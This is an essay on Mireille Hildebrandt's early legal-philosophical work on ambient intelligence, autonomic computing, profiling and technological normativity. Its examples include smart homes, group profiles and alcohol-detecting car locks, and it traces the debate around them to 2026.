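# Mireille Hildebrandt's early work on ambient intelligence and autonomic computing

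## Hildebrandt's early work and the technologies it was about

Mireille Hildebrandt is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who studies how computing affects law. Between about 2006 and 2014 she wrote a series of texts about technologies that mostly did not exist yet: homes, cars and kitchens full of hidden sensors and computers that would observe people, predict what they wanted and act on the prediction without asking. Engineers and the European Commission called this ambient intelligence. Hildebrandt wanted to know what would remain of the legal idea of a responsible person in such surroundings. She often argued from everyday cases, such as a house that anticipates what its occupant wants, a fridge that orders a loaf of bread that kills the man next door, or a car that will not start for a drunk driver.

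### Career and main texts

Hildebrandt worked on criminal law before she turned to computing. According to a biography on the site of the analyst firm KuppingerCole, she began in cultural anthropology, switched to law at Leiden, and wrote her doctoral thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam on the philosophy of criminal law. She stayed in Rotterdam as associate professor of jurisprudence. From 2002 she was also on secondment to Law Science Technology and Society (LSTS), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and in January 2011 she also took up a chair in the computer science institute at Radboud University Nijmegen.

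Much of the early work grew out of FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), a research network that the European Union funded. It ran from April 2004 to June 2009, and VUB's project record credits the Brussels team with leading its work on profiling, which means finding patterns in large sets of data and applying them to people whose data match. Hildebrandt coordinated that part. In 2005 she co-edited a FIDIS report on the subject, Schreurs, Hildebrandt and colleagues' *Report on Actual and Possible Profiling Techniques*, and in 2008 a book with Serge Gutwirth, *Profiling the European Citizen*. The texts that matter most for her argument about agency and law are these:

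- Hildebrandt (2007), *Ambient Intelligence, Criminal Liability and Democracy*, in print 2008. Who answers for a crime when intelligent machines start or steer the behaviour, and what does that do to democracy?
- Hildebrandt (2008), *A Vision of Ambient Law*. Can legal protection go into the technical infrastructure itself, as well as into texts?
- Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops (2010), *The Challenges of Ambient Law and Legal Protection in the Profiling Era*. What protection do people need against automated profiling, and can written law supply it?
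- Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), *Bridging the Accountability Gap*. Should the law give rights to new kinds of entity in the information society?
- Hildebrandt and Rouvroy (2011), *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing*, an edited volume. What becomes of human agency, and of the law that relies on it, once artificial systems govern themselves?

### Ambient intelligence

The idea has an American precursor in what Weiser's group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto called ubiquitous computing. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) described hundreds of computers in every room, as unremarkable as the wiring in the walls. The prototypes ranged from clip-on badges to screens the size of a blackboard. Receivers around the building picked up each badge, so that a door opened only for the right wearer and telephone calls followed people from office to office.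 Weiser stressed that this took little machine intelligence, because a computer that can merely identify the room it is in can adapt its behaviour in useful ways.

Ambient intelligence added intelligence to the hidden computers. The phrase came from Philips, whose board commissioned internal workshops in 1998 on the future of consumer electronics. The European Commission's advisory group on information technology, ISTAG, adopted it in a vision statement the following year, and in May 2000 commissioned scenarios showing how ordinary people might live with the technology in 2010. About 35 experts helped write them, under a working group chaired by a Philips executive. ERCIM's *Ambient Intelligence*, an introduction to the subject from a consortium of European research institutes, called the result essentially an elaboration of Weiser's ideas.

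*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) describes a day in the lives of a few people. Maria, on a business trip, walks through immigration while a device on her wrist handles the identity checks, and her hotel room adjusts to her as she enters. Carmen's fridge shows her a cake recipe and highlights the missing milk and eggs. Dimitrios wears a "Digital Me", whose settings he had meant to keep up to date but never did. It answers his calls in an imitation of his voice. When his wife calls, it tries to put her off in a short conversation, then classes the call as urgent enough to disturb him. It also passes medical information to a stranger who takes the same heart drugs, without revealing Dimitrios's name.

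Ducatel and colleagues presented these scenarios as provocations and said they were not forecasts. But Eden (2026), in *How close are we to a vision for 2010?*, a blog post written 25 years after the scenarios came out, recalls a sincere belief that computers would become this pervasive and well integrated. The experts wanted the "off-switch" to stay within reach of ordinary people, because such technologies could easily come to feel like "them controlling us". They also wanted the technology to be unobtrusive and often invisible. These two wishes are hard to reconcile, because it is hard to switch off something one has not noticed.

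The scenarios were intended to guide research spending under the EU's Sixth Framework Programme, which also funded FIDIS. Hildebrandt was therefore examining the vision from inside the research effort meant to bring it about, which may explain why she took it so seriously as an engineering prospect.

### Computing that does not wait to be asked

By 2001 IBM had concluded that people could not keep all these machines running for much longer. Kephart and Chess (2003) set out the company's case in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Large systems already ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and merging two of them could occupy expert programmers for months. They warned that with trillions of devices online, the dream of pervasive computing could turn into a nightmare. IBM proposed computing systems that manage themselves, and called this autonomic computing after the autonomic nervous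 system, which regulates heart rate and temperature without conscious control.

In Kephart and Chess's design, each component, such as a database or a printer, has a software manager. The manager monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out. Together, the managers are supposed to configure, tune, repair and defend the whole system. Suppose an accounting system installs an upgrade of five new modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system goes back to the old version, uses its log files to identify the module that caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer. People still set the goals, but Kephart and Chess expected the human role to shrink in stages. Software would at first only gather information for administrators, then recommend actions, and eventually make the lower-level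 decisions itself.

Hildebrandt treats autonomic computing as a precondition of ambient intelligence, and her reason goes beyond IBM's worry about maintenance. An environment that needed its occupants' input for every adjustment would defeat its own purpose, so it must collect data, search the data for patterns and adapt itself without human intervention. In this view, the room regulates a person's external environment much as the nervous system regulates the internal one.

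Hildebrandt stretches the term "autonomic computing". IBM used it for systems that look after themselves, following aims set by an administrator. She uses it for systems that look after a person and infer their aims from that person's past behaviour. The legal problems come almost entirely from this inference, since a server that only repairs itself raises few questions about free will.

Hildebrandt calls the second feature "proactive", a term she takes from the computer scientist David Tennenhouse. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) observed that computer science had spent forty years on interactive machines, which wait for a user's input. Yet only about 150 million (2 per cent) of the eight billion or more processors due for deployment that year would go into such machines. Most of the rest would be embedded in other objects, in contact with the physical world and often reacting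 faster than any human could. Tennenhouse argued that people would have to move from working in the loop to supervising from "above" it. He was thinking mainly of sensors, control systems and robots. Hildebrandt also applies the term to computing that predicts a person's preferences and acts on them before the person has expressed them or even become aware of them.

In Hildebrandt's example, a system might find a correlation between the length of the pauses in someone's typing and when they get up to make coffee, and so predict quite accurately when they will do it. The typist may not know the pattern exists. By this test, Carmen's fridge is still mostly interactive, since she completes the order herself on its screen. Dimitrios's Digital Me is much closer to what worried Hildebrandt.

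### What criminal law and democracy take for granted

Hildebrandt mentions Lawrence Lessig's prediction that customised environments would lock people into versions of their own past behaviour, Daniel Solove's concern about records that never fade, and Cass Sunstein's concern about citizens who no longer meet dissent. She sets these aside for a more basic problem. Modern criminal liability rests on a concept of agency that ties together individual freedom, intentional action and individual accountability. She argues that it needs this concept for two reasons. Punishment expresses censure, and it makes no sense to censure something that is not an agent. In a democracy, the decision about what to punish also needs the consent of citizens who deliberate and take part, and they must be agents to do so.

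If a network of machines contributes to a crime, the candidates for blame include a single device, the whole network, the programmers, the company that set up the service for profit, and the user who acted on decisions made without her conscious awareness. Hildebrandt writes that the theoretical framework behind individual criminal liability "crumbles" in a world partly ruled by autonomic computing.

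Hildebrandt concedes in a note on Benjamin Libet's experiments that the framework was already shaky. Many readers have taken those experiments as proof that brain activity precedes the conscious decision to act and that free will is therefore an illusion. In his 2012 review of the book she edited with Rouvroy, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh similarly observed that philosophers regularly invoke science against the law's assumptions about human action, and that artefacts now challenge those assumptions too. The two challenges differ in their consequences for liability. Whatever Libet measured took place inside the person who acted, so a court still knows whom to summon. When part of the decision is made in a network that belongs to several companies, the court may not know which of them to summon, or whether to summon the person instead.

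Hildebrandt sees three ways to react to a world partly run by autonomic computing. One can reject it, on the ground that it would mean the end of human civilisation. One can insist that subjects and objects remain separable, and keep searching the chain of people and things until finding a responsible human. Or one can try to rethink democracy and the rule of law so that they take account of what things do.

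She chooses to rethink, but she grants that each of the alternatives would be right about some possible future. She agrees that human society as we know it would be gone if autonomic computing ran everything, and she counts such doom scenarios as a reason to start thinking early enough to prevent them. If ambient intelligence turned out to be "a bridge too far", the search for a responsible human might well be enough for the few, strictly regulated systems that were built. In 2010, the year of the scenarios, researchers in the field were still spending much of their effort building basic systems from scratch. Writing in 2007, she thought that nobody could tell which way things would go, and that the only serious option was to speculate about the consequences and invent ways of dealing with them.

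Hildebrandt also has a conservative motive in wanting to preserve the achievements of constitutional democracy, which developed with written law. She regards constitutional democracy as a historical artefact that nobody can take for granted. If information technology displaces writing as the medium in which a society regulates itself, she thinks the protections that came with writing will not automatically carry over.

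Uncertainty about the future seems a sound reason to prepare, since thinking ahead takes little effort. It is a weaker reason not to search for a responsible human, because it does not show that the search would fail in the world Hildebrandt's examples describe, where machines run some things and people run others. To show that, she needs an account of what the machines contribute, and she turns to the philosophy of technology for one.

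### Actants

The French anthropologist of science Bruno Latour uses the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that acts in the sense of making a difference. One of his examples is a speed bump, which slows cars down. Someone explaining why traffic on a street is slow has to mention the bump, whether or not they believe it has a mind. With this word, one can describe what people and things do while leaving open why they do it.

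Hildebrandt says explicitly that calling a thing an actant does not credit it with intentions. Nor does it imply that things determine what humans do. Latour avoids the word "actor" because philosophers traditionally connect action with intention. "Agent" would be no better, because computer scientists routinely use it for pieces of software. The term "actant" also leaves open whether anything other than a human being could deserve punishment.

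Hildebrandt takes her definition of an actant from Pierre Lévy, a philosopher of cyberspace, who describes it as "everything that makes a difference within a network". She can therefore count either a single fridge or the network it belongs to as an actant, depending on the level at which an effect arises. She needs to count networks because what she calls distributed intelligence comes from the connections between devices and cannot be traced to any one of them. She also draws on Lévy for the idea that one thing can be necessary for another without making it inevitable, a relation she calls "underdetermined". There would be no fish without water, but the sea did not have to produce vertebrates and might have held only algae and molluscs. Similarly, modern science could not have arisen without printing, but printing did not guarantee that it would.

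Her other source is post-phenomenology, chiefly the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. They hold that tools shape what their users perceive and do. An astronomer with a telescope sees and argues about different things from one without. But a tool's influence also depends on how people use it. Text messaging surprised phone operators by becoming their biggest source of profit, and it made possible kinds of communication that the makers of mobile phones had never conceived of. Hildebrandt concludes that nobody can judge a technology good, bad or neutral in the abstract; one has to look at a particular device in a particular setting. Ihde and Verbeek both later wrote chapters for Hildebrandt and Rouvroy's 2011 volume, whose contributors disagreed about how much autonomic computing threatened human agency.

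## A home that anticipates its occupant: profiling and human agency

In her articles of 2008 and 2010, Hildebrandt describes a home that learns when its occupant gets up and how she takes her coffee, and predicts from the pauses in her typing when she will next want some. Wireless tags, sensors and cameras supply the data on movement, temperature and sound. As an example of the enthusiasm for such homes, Hildebrandt quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, who imagined a toaster that would remember its owner, check the refrigerator for bread, and keep track of calories. She thinks people living among such objects might feel as if things had come alive.

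A good butler could do most of this too. The house differs in how it acquires its knowledge of the occupant and in how little she can find out about that knowledge.

### From a pause to a cup of coffee

Profiling starts with recording. The keyboard logs the time of each keystroke, the coffee machine logs when it runs, and a database stores these entries, each trivial on its own.

Software then mines the database for correlations, a process that computer scientists call knowledge discovery in databases. Data mining needs no theory, whereas a psychologist might begin with a theory about tiredness and collect data to test it. It also doesn't explain the correlations it finds. Long pauses might be due to fatigue, boredom or thirst, and the prediction works equally well whatever the cause.

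Finally, the system compares live data with the pattern and acts when they match. The pattern may come from the occupant's own past, but a newly installed system has no record of that, so it has to start with a group profile, a pattern found in other people's data.

As an invented example, suppose a company studies 1,000 people who often pause for a long time while typing in the morning. It finds that 800 of them habitually fetch coffee within ten minutes of a long pause, compared with 300 in every 1,000 other people. The profile is valid, in that the difference is large and would appear again in a fresh sample. So the company's houses start the coffee machine whenever one of these people pauses. But one of them, Anna, pauses because she has arthritis in her fingers, and she only drinks tea. The house is therefore wrong about her every morning, rather than one morning in five, even though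 it is right about 80 per cent of the group. Studying a million people would make that percentage more precise, but the house would still be wrong about Anna. Writers on profiling call such a profile non-distributive, because what is true of the group does not hold for each member.

Anna loses very little here, but the same arithmetic applies to more serious matters. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 60 in 1,000 long pausers develop a nerve disease, compared with 10 in 1,000 other people. An insurer would have a sound statistical reason to charge all long pausers more, but 940 in every 1,000 of them would pay the higher price without ever getting the disease.

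The house could correct its mistake by observing Anna for a few weeks and building a profile of her alone. This would require much more data about her, so she probably can't have both fewer mistakes and less observation.

### Four vulnerabilities

Hildebrandt and Koops listed four ways profiling leaves people vulnerable. Wrong categorisation is the easiest to understand and probably the easiest to reduce. Anna's unwanted coffee is a harmless example of it.

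They also named the loss of privacy and autonomy. The information scholar Philip Agre defined the right to privacy as "freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's own identity", and *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence* (Rouvroy, 2008) also starts from this definition. Suppose a neighbour of Anna's is trying to give up coffee, and the company that runs the neighbour's house also sells it. If the company's software can predict when her resolve is weakest, it can have a cup ready at that moment. The prediction is correct and she drinks the coffee, but she has lost some control over what kind of person she becomes.

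The next risks are discrimination and stigmatisation. Long pauses in typing may be linked to age or disability, so the insurer could end up treating people differently on grounds the law forbids without recording those grounds. The people affected would also find it hard to organise and complain together because, unlike women or members of a religious minority, they would not know that they had been grouped.

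The last vulnerability is the lack of due process, meaning a fair chance to learn of a decision and contest it. Someone quoted a high insurance premium sees only the price. European data protection law at the time gave her rights over data about herself, but a group profile comes largely from data about other people. Hildebrandt and Koops concluded that written rights would not be enough and proposed also building legal protection into the technology, an approach they called Ambient Law.

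Better statistics would help Anna and some of the people whom the insurer overcharges. But they would do nothing for due process and would make it easier to exploit the neighbour's weak moments, so much of Hildebrandt's concern is about accurate profiling.

### Reading and being read

Before Anna speaks at a meeting, she has some idea of what her colleagues expect of her and how they will take what she says. Hildebrandt calls this double anticipation. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing, and Hildebrandt thinks they form their identities partly this way. Anna discovers how others see her, and she can live up to that picture, resist it or play with it.

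The law relies on the same ability. A legal subject is someone the law treats as having rights and duties and can hold to account. To hold Anna to account for an action, a court has to assume that she could roughly foresee how others would interpret it, and it must let her argue for a different interpretation.

A profiled home anticipates its occupant much more than she can anticipate it. If a butler noticed that Anna's neighbour always wanted coffee after staring at her screen, the neighbour could see him notice. She could tell him to stop, or stare at the screen on purpose to get a cup. She cannot do this with a correlation she doesn't know about, found in data she didn't know existed. Hildebrandt adds that such an environment responds to "what I will probably want", which may differ from what a person thinks or says she wants, and may even be more accurate.

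The occupant also adapts to the house. If coffee appears at twenty to eleven every day, she will probably get used to drinking it then, and the new data will confirm the prediction that produced the coffee. This could lead to the lock-in that Lessig predicted, and the occupant would find it hard to tell whether the system had detected her habit or created it.

A job applicant can't know exactly what an interviewer thought of her, but she can make a reasonable guess and ask for feedback because the two usually share a language and conventions. No such convention would help Anna guess that her house links pauses in her typing to coffee. She can still learn how she comes across from friends, colleagues and perhaps a judge, so the house removes only part of what she needs. How much this matters depends on how much of their life a person spends in places like it, and in 2010 nearly everyone spent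 very little.

### The 2011 dispute

The blurb of Hildebrandt and Rouvroy's volume raises the question of whether autonomic computing changes human agency or merely reveals that we "were never, in this sense, 'human' anyway". Ihde, who wrote the opening chapter, thought the question was premature.

Ihde wrote that autonomic computing did not exist and perhaps never would, and he compared it to one of Cervantes's windmills. The plans for self-managing systems reminded him of the early years of artificial intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither happened on time. IBM's chess computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AI systems had proved important theorems by 2026. Ihde considered predictions of disaster just as exaggerated as the promises.

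He preferred to look at how technologies actually develop, and borrowed Latour's history of the diesel engine. Rudolf Diesel began with a thermodynamic ideal. Getting the fuel to burn properly took huge pumps, the engines kept stalling, licensees returned them and asked for refunds, and Diesel went bankrupt. By the time a manufacturer could sell a reliable engine, around 1908, the design was very different from the one Diesel had patented.

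Ihde's doubt was reasonable in 2011, but he aimed it mainly at IBM's self-repairing networks. Anna's house would need only a keyboard log, a database and a statistical program, all of which existed when he was writing. Since then, companies have begun to sell assistants that are proactive in Hildebrandt's sense. In September 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Pulse, which does research overnight without being asked and presents the results the next day. It infers what a user will want to know from past conversations and feedback, and from email and a calendar if the user connects them. It doesn't need tags or cameras in the kitchen. This fits Ihde's diesel story fairly well, since the technology arrived late and in a form its planners had not expected.

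Other contributors accepted that the technology might come but doubted that it would take away something people used to have. According to Coeckelbergh's review of *Law, Human Agency, and Autonomic Computing* (2012), the chapter by the Dutch philosophers Jos de Mul and Bibi van den Berg argues that human action has always been "remote controlled" to some extent. Verbeek similarly looked for an ethics that starts from the entanglement of people and technology. Both chapters rest on the view that nobody can define human beings apart from their technology. De Mul has long been interested in the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, and titled his introduction to *Plessner's Philosophical Anthropology* (2014) "Artificial by Nature". The idea is still current. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli wants to move past what the essay's subtitle calls the fantasy of absolute self-sovereignty.

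This answer works well against someone who believes in a self that nothing has influenced, but less well against Hildebrandt, who accepts that tools shape their users and does not rely on such a self. An alarm clock shapes Anna's morning too, but she knows what it does and sets the time herself. Even if people have always acted under outside influence, it still matters whether they can notice a particular influence and do something about it.

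De Mul (2010), in *Moral Machines*, argued that handing moral agency to machines need not undermine autonomy and might enhance it. He distinguished three stages. Designers first build values and norms into an artefact, people later let machines choose the means, and finally they let machines choose both the means and the goals. In the smart home, a coffee machine that switches itself off to save energy would belong to the first stage. If the neighbour decides to drink less coffee and lets the house choose how to help her, she has handed over the means, and she may well succeed where willpower failed. De Mul's claim is harder to defend once the house also decides that she ought to drink less.

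The sociologist Jannis Kallinikos reached a similar conclusion about data. Hildebrandt asks whether autonomic computing erodes people's capacity to act autonomously, and Kallinikos finds the answer ambiguous because data processing can just as well increase that capacity. For example, a log of coffee and sleep might show the neighbour why she lies awake. But she would have to be able to read the log, and the house Hildebrandt describes does not offer her one.

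The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword wanted to clarify what autonomy and responsibility mean before deciding how machines affect them. He defended the idea of a community of rights, a society whose basic commitment is to respect its members' rights as agents. Applied to the house, this suggests asking whether Anna agreed to hand over the decision about her coffee and whether she can take it back. A lawyer can work with both questions, but the questions assume someone capable of agreeing, and several of Brownsword's fellow contributors criticised the modern picture of that person.

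According to Coeckelbergh, Massimo Durante, Hyo Yoon Kang and Rouvroy all argued against the Cartesian subject, a mind that stands apart from its body and directs it. If the law can no longer rely on such a subject, legal responsibility must attach to something else. Durante proposed the trace in *Rethinking Human Identity in the Age of Autonomic Computing* (2011), meaning the record that actions leave in digital systems and that everyone can refer to. A trace would show which pause in Anna's typing started the coffee machine, but it is less clear how it would establish who ought to answer for the result.

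Rouvroy made the most political case. Her chapter, *Technology, virtuality and utopia* (2011), describes an increasingly statistical way of governing people, most visible in security and marketing. She thought it endangered a person's "virtuality", meaning what a person is not yet but might become. All the evidence may show that Anna's neighbour drinks coffee, yet she may be about to stop. A system that deals only with her statistical profile leaves little room for that change. Rouvroy thought that political life also depends on this virtuality.

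Rouvroy's 2008 article had already named two mechanisms. One is "anticipative conformity", where people who expect constant observation adjust their behaviour in advance. She mentions a system, described in a Microsoft patent application, that would let managers monitor employees' heart rate, brain signals and facial expressions through wireless sensors. The other is a "dilution" of human agency as intentions spread over networks of people and machines. Rouvroy values privacy because it helps citizens develop the independence and deliberative skill that a democracy needs. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) used the term "data behaviourism" for knowledge about people that bypasses their own account of their reasons.

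Rouvroy describes how people conform in advance because they know that someone is watching, while Hildebrandt describes how double anticipation fails because they do not know how the watcher interprets them. An employee wearing Microsoft's sensors could suffer from both problems. She would know that the software was assessing her face, but not which expression counted against her.

Hildebrandt takes a position between these camps. She agrees with Verbeek and de Mul that technology has always helped shape people, and concludes that changing it can destroy something valuable. Like Brownsword, she wants to preserve the kind of person whom the law can address. She shares Rouvroy's fear for the formation of identity, but Rouvroy analyses a form of government, while Hildebrandt examines in her chapter the conditions that must be met before a court can hold someone criminally accountable.

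### Flies, sensors and houses

Coeckelbergh welcomed the book as original and informed by the facts, and was glad to see continental philosophers join a debate dominated by analytic philosophy. He was less convinced that the two disciplines had met as promised, because law became prominent only in the third part, most contributors shared a tradition, and their topics ranged widely, from identity and personhood to intentionality. The word "agency" was meant to connect these topics, but he pointed out that it brings philosophical assumptions of its own, mainly from English-language analytic philosophy.

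Coeckelbergh also asked why the subject was urgent. Ihde's main example was a picture of a fly in the urinals at Amsterdam airport. Men aim at it, and it reportedly reduced spillage on the floor by 80 per cent. Coeckelbergh wondered why anyone should discuss autonomic computing at all if it raises the same problems as a picture of a fly and is only the fantasy of a (perhaps old-fashioned) system administrator.

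Hildebrandt gave part of an answer in 2007, when discussing liability. She conceded that less advanced technologies had posed many of the same problems, but claimed that distributed intelligence makes them more urgent. Ihde's example of urinals with a picture of a fly in them allows a more specific answer for the house. The fly is the same for every man, and anyone who looks down can see it and work out what it is for. Ihde describes a double interpretation, in which the technology is an attempt to predict and influence people while they try to guess what it "wants" from them. This is close to double anticipation, which succeeds in the case of the fly.

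The urinals also have a sensor that controls the flush. Ihde considered it more "autonomic" than the etched fly because the user does not deal with it directly. The sensor works out of sight without harming anyone's identity, so invisibility alone cannot be the problem. Unlike the fly, the house keeps a lasting record of one person, draws inferences from it that she cannot guess, and changes how it treats her as the record grows.

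However, lenders were profiling customers by scoring them long before anyone talked about ambient intelligence, so Coeckelbergh's question keeps some of its force, and Hildebrandt can claim only a large difference of degree. Her domestic example also makes her case look weaker than it is. The neighbour can see from the cup of coffee on the counter that the system expected her to want one, and she can pour it down the sink. The insurance customer pays the quoted price with no way of knowing that her typing affected it.

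## A car that will not start for a drunk driver: technology as a source of rules

In the smart home, Anna's neighbour can still pour the coffee down the sink, but some technologies leave no such choice. Hildebrandt's example is a car that checks how much the driver has drunk when he gets in. If he is over the limit, one version flashes a red light on the dashboard for as long as he drives, while the other will not start. Both versions can use the same sensor and limit, but only the first lets him drive home despite the light.

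### Rules that can and cannot be broken

Hildebrandt describes the difference using the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs something people can do even if they break the rule. Someone who leaves her seat belt unfastened may have to pay a fine, but the car still moves. A constitutive rule is a condition of doing the thing at all. A couple who fail to register their marriage commit no offence, but they are not married. The red light is a regulative rule of driving, while the starter lock is constitutive because a drunk driver cannot start the car.

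Lawyers normally apply this distinction to legal rules, but *Legal and Technological Normativity* (Hildebrandt, 2008) extends it to devices. Hildebrandt uses "technological normativity" to mean the way a device or infrastructure induces, enforces, inhibits or rules out behaviour. She uses the term without judging whether the effect is good, and the effect is often planned but need not be. One of her examples is Latour's Berlin key, which a resident has to push through the keyhole to the inside of the door. Once inside, the resident can only close the door by turning the key and locking it.

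A statute against drunk driving can only be regulative. Parliament can make a driving licence conditional on sobriety, which takes away a drunk driver's right to drive but not his ability. Hildebrandt traces this limit to the medium of modern law, written and printed text. People have to read and interpret a text, and then decide whether to comply. A sensor wired to the engine can stop a drunk driver from starting the car without relying on his interpretation or decision. It can therefore achieve a degree of compliance that a statute cannot, because the driver has no opportunity to commit the offence.

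Hildebrandt imagines a diabetic patient whose clothes contain sensors. The system is constitutive if it blocks the patient's access to certain foods, and regulative if it only shows her the readings with some advice. Hildebrandt concedes that the constant self-monitoring in the regulative version can discipline a person more strictly than an automatic block would.

Some legal theorists doubt that a starter lock imposes a norm. According to Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Brownsword thinks that a technology which removes a choice is no longer normative, because it only determines what people can and cannot do. Ződi and Bódig agree that a norm can guide someone only if that person could disobey it, but add that the norm usually now applies to someone else. The drunk driver has nothing to obey, but a law requiring starter locks would be an ordinary regulative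 rule for the carmaker, which could leave the lock out and face the penalty. Ződi and Bódig reject Hildebrandt's broad concept of normativity because it sets aside the intentions and duties of designers.

They are right that a lawyer should look for the people responsible for the lock. But Hildebrandt's concept is still useful for effects that nobody intended. Suppose the sensor needs a strong breath, and a sober woman with a lung disease cannot start her car. No legislator or engineer meant to stop her from driving.

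### Three arguments against code as law

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig argued that software constrains people on the internet much as law does, and that society should therefore choose its software deliberately. Many lawyers and engineers concluded that a democracy should use whichever instrument works best, whether a statute, a market or code. Hildebrandt reconstructs the first criticisms of this view, by Brownsword and Lee Tien, as three arguments.

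One objection is that code lacks democratic legitimacy. Legislatures debate statutes in public, while companies and laboratories develop technologies without asking the people who will live with them. Hildebrandt accepts this as a description, but argues that it only shows that code should have to survive democratic scrutiny first. She rejects the stronger claim that politics cannot or should not govern research and business, because a legal framework gives both their relative independence. She prefers to read the objection as a demand to extend democracy to technology. Engineers would have to present their plans to the people affected, and lay people would help assess a technology while its design could still change.

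The next argument is that code takes away the freedom to disobey. Hildebrandt replies that this depends on the design, as the flashing light shows, and that a device that rules out a crime also protects the potential victim's freedom. She then asks whether people have a moral right to break the criminal law, perhaps because they could not exercise moral judgement if crime were impossible. She thinks they do not, because "we cannot imagine explaining this to the victim".

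Yet Hildebrandt objects to the starter lock. People cannot always know in advance whether an action will count as a crime. A court decides that afterwards, once it has examined the evidence and heard the accused, who may argue that what he did was not the offence in question. She cites a husband who claimed that forcing his wife to have sex was not rape under English common law. He lost, so a court can also rule against the accused on what an offence means. The lock prevents the action, so there is never a hearing. Hildebrandt concludes that constitutive technology seems to contradict the presumption of innocence.

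The last argument combines the other two. If a technology enforces its rules completely and nobody affected had a say in its introduction, it bypasses both the legislature and the courts. Hildebrandt then treats these as separate problems, because solving one doesn't solve the other. Even if parliament voted for starter locks after a full debate, the driver would have no way to contest what the lock did to him.

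Hildebrandt also thinks Lessig treated law and code as separate domains, and so overlooked that law itself depends on a technology, the printed text. She adds that he had no answer to the democratic deficit that would arise if governments carried out their policies through technology instead of law.

### A passenger who needs a hospital

To test Hildebrandt's position with a hypothetical case, suppose Paul has drunk half a bottle of wine at a remote cottage when his friend has a heart attack. The ambulance will take an hour, and the hospital is twenty minutes away by car. If a statute merely forbids him to drive, or the car merely flashes a warning light, Paul can still drive. If the police stop him, he can plead necessity, a defence in many legal systems for people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm. A court may reject the plea, perhaps because a sober neighbour could have driven.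 If the car has a lock that prevents a drunk driver from starting it, Paul can't drive his friend to the hospital, and they have to wait for the ambulance.

Paul's case supports Hildebrandt's distinction between the right to commit crimes and the right to a defence. He needs a chance to argue that this particular journey was not wrong, which doesn't require a right to drive drunk. Her appeal to the victim also counts against the lock here, since it would be hard to explain the lock to the friend's family.

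But "presumption of innocence" seems the wrong name for what Paul loses, which is the chance to act first and justify himself later. The car does not convict or punish him, and it would have stayed locked even if everyone had agreed that he was blameless. Guard rails and locked doors also stop people without a hearing, and few people see them as accusations.

An emergency override could restore it, especially if the car recorded each use and the driver had to account for it. The lock would then be regulative again, and some drunk drivers would use the override without an emergency. Hildebrandt's argument cannot settle whether the override would prevent more deaths than it caused, which is an empirical question.

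### Two jobs for criminal law

Hildebrandt does not treat the missing hearing as decisive in every case, because of her general views of law and technology. Some theorists see criminal law mainly as a limit on power. On this view, governments would punish people anyway, and the law forces them to prove their case before an independent judge. Others see criminal law as a tool for reaching policy goals such as safer roads. Hildebrandt adopts a relational conception from the legal scholars Foqué and 't Hart, in which the same law does both. The law that empowers the state to punish drunk drivers also requires it to hold a trial first. She thinks the two functions can be distinguished but should not be separated, since trading one against the other puts both at risk.

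Her view of technology is pluralist. She rejects the view that technology as a whole is a blessing or a catastrophe. She also rejects the view that it is a neutral tool, because every device makes some actions easier or harder. If law and technology were both mere tools, a government could replace a statute with a starter lock as soon as the lock prevented more deaths. On the relational conception, comparing only the deaths prevented leaves out the protection that a trial gives. One has to ask whether the particular device preserves any of that protection.

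Hildebrandt accepts smart cars that make it impossible to drive well above the speed limit, and thinks people should be willing to give up that option. However, she has "serious doubts" about systems that restrict specific individuals because a calculation marks them as more prone to negligence or wrongdoing. She calls this actuarial justice and doubts that it could still count as criminal law in a constitutional democracy.

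Her argument about hearings does not support this line by itself, because a speed limiter also gives the driver no chance to defend himself, and Paul might want to break the speed limit too. Her work on profiling provides the better reason. A speed limit is public and applies to everyone, and a driver can compare the sign with his speedometer. A risk score restricts him because of what similar people have done, although he may never do it himself and may not know which similarity counted against him. The presumption of innocence also applies much better to the risk score than to the starter lock, since he has not yet done anything.

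American states already have laws on ignition interlocks, which require a breath sample before the engine will start. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety agency, describes them as proven effective among drivers with a previous conviction for drunk driving. Such a device restricts a specific person who is likely to offend again, but only after a court has heard his case. So the objection to actuarial justice seems to be more about restricting people before any hearing than about treating individuals differently.

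### The car in 2026

US law now calls for Hildebrandt's second car, although nobody can yet buy one. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in all new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers "passively", without any action on their part, and prevents or limits driving, so a flashing light alone would not be enough. The rule was due in November 2024. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that it still had no rule, because it knew of no product on the market that detected drunk drivers both passively and accurately. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving disagrees, and describes the technology as already existing in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026). In July, Hughes (2026) assured readers in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* that the government would not switch off their cars remotely the following year.

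The case for such a rule is strong. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver over the limit, about 30 per cent of all traffic deaths. But sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. It warns that even a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors annually. That looks too low, because a detector that was wrong about one trip in every thousand would stop about 227 million sober trips and about 127 million drunk ones. Nearly two thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Their defence, that they had not been drinking too much, would be simpler than Paul's, but they would have no one to present it to.

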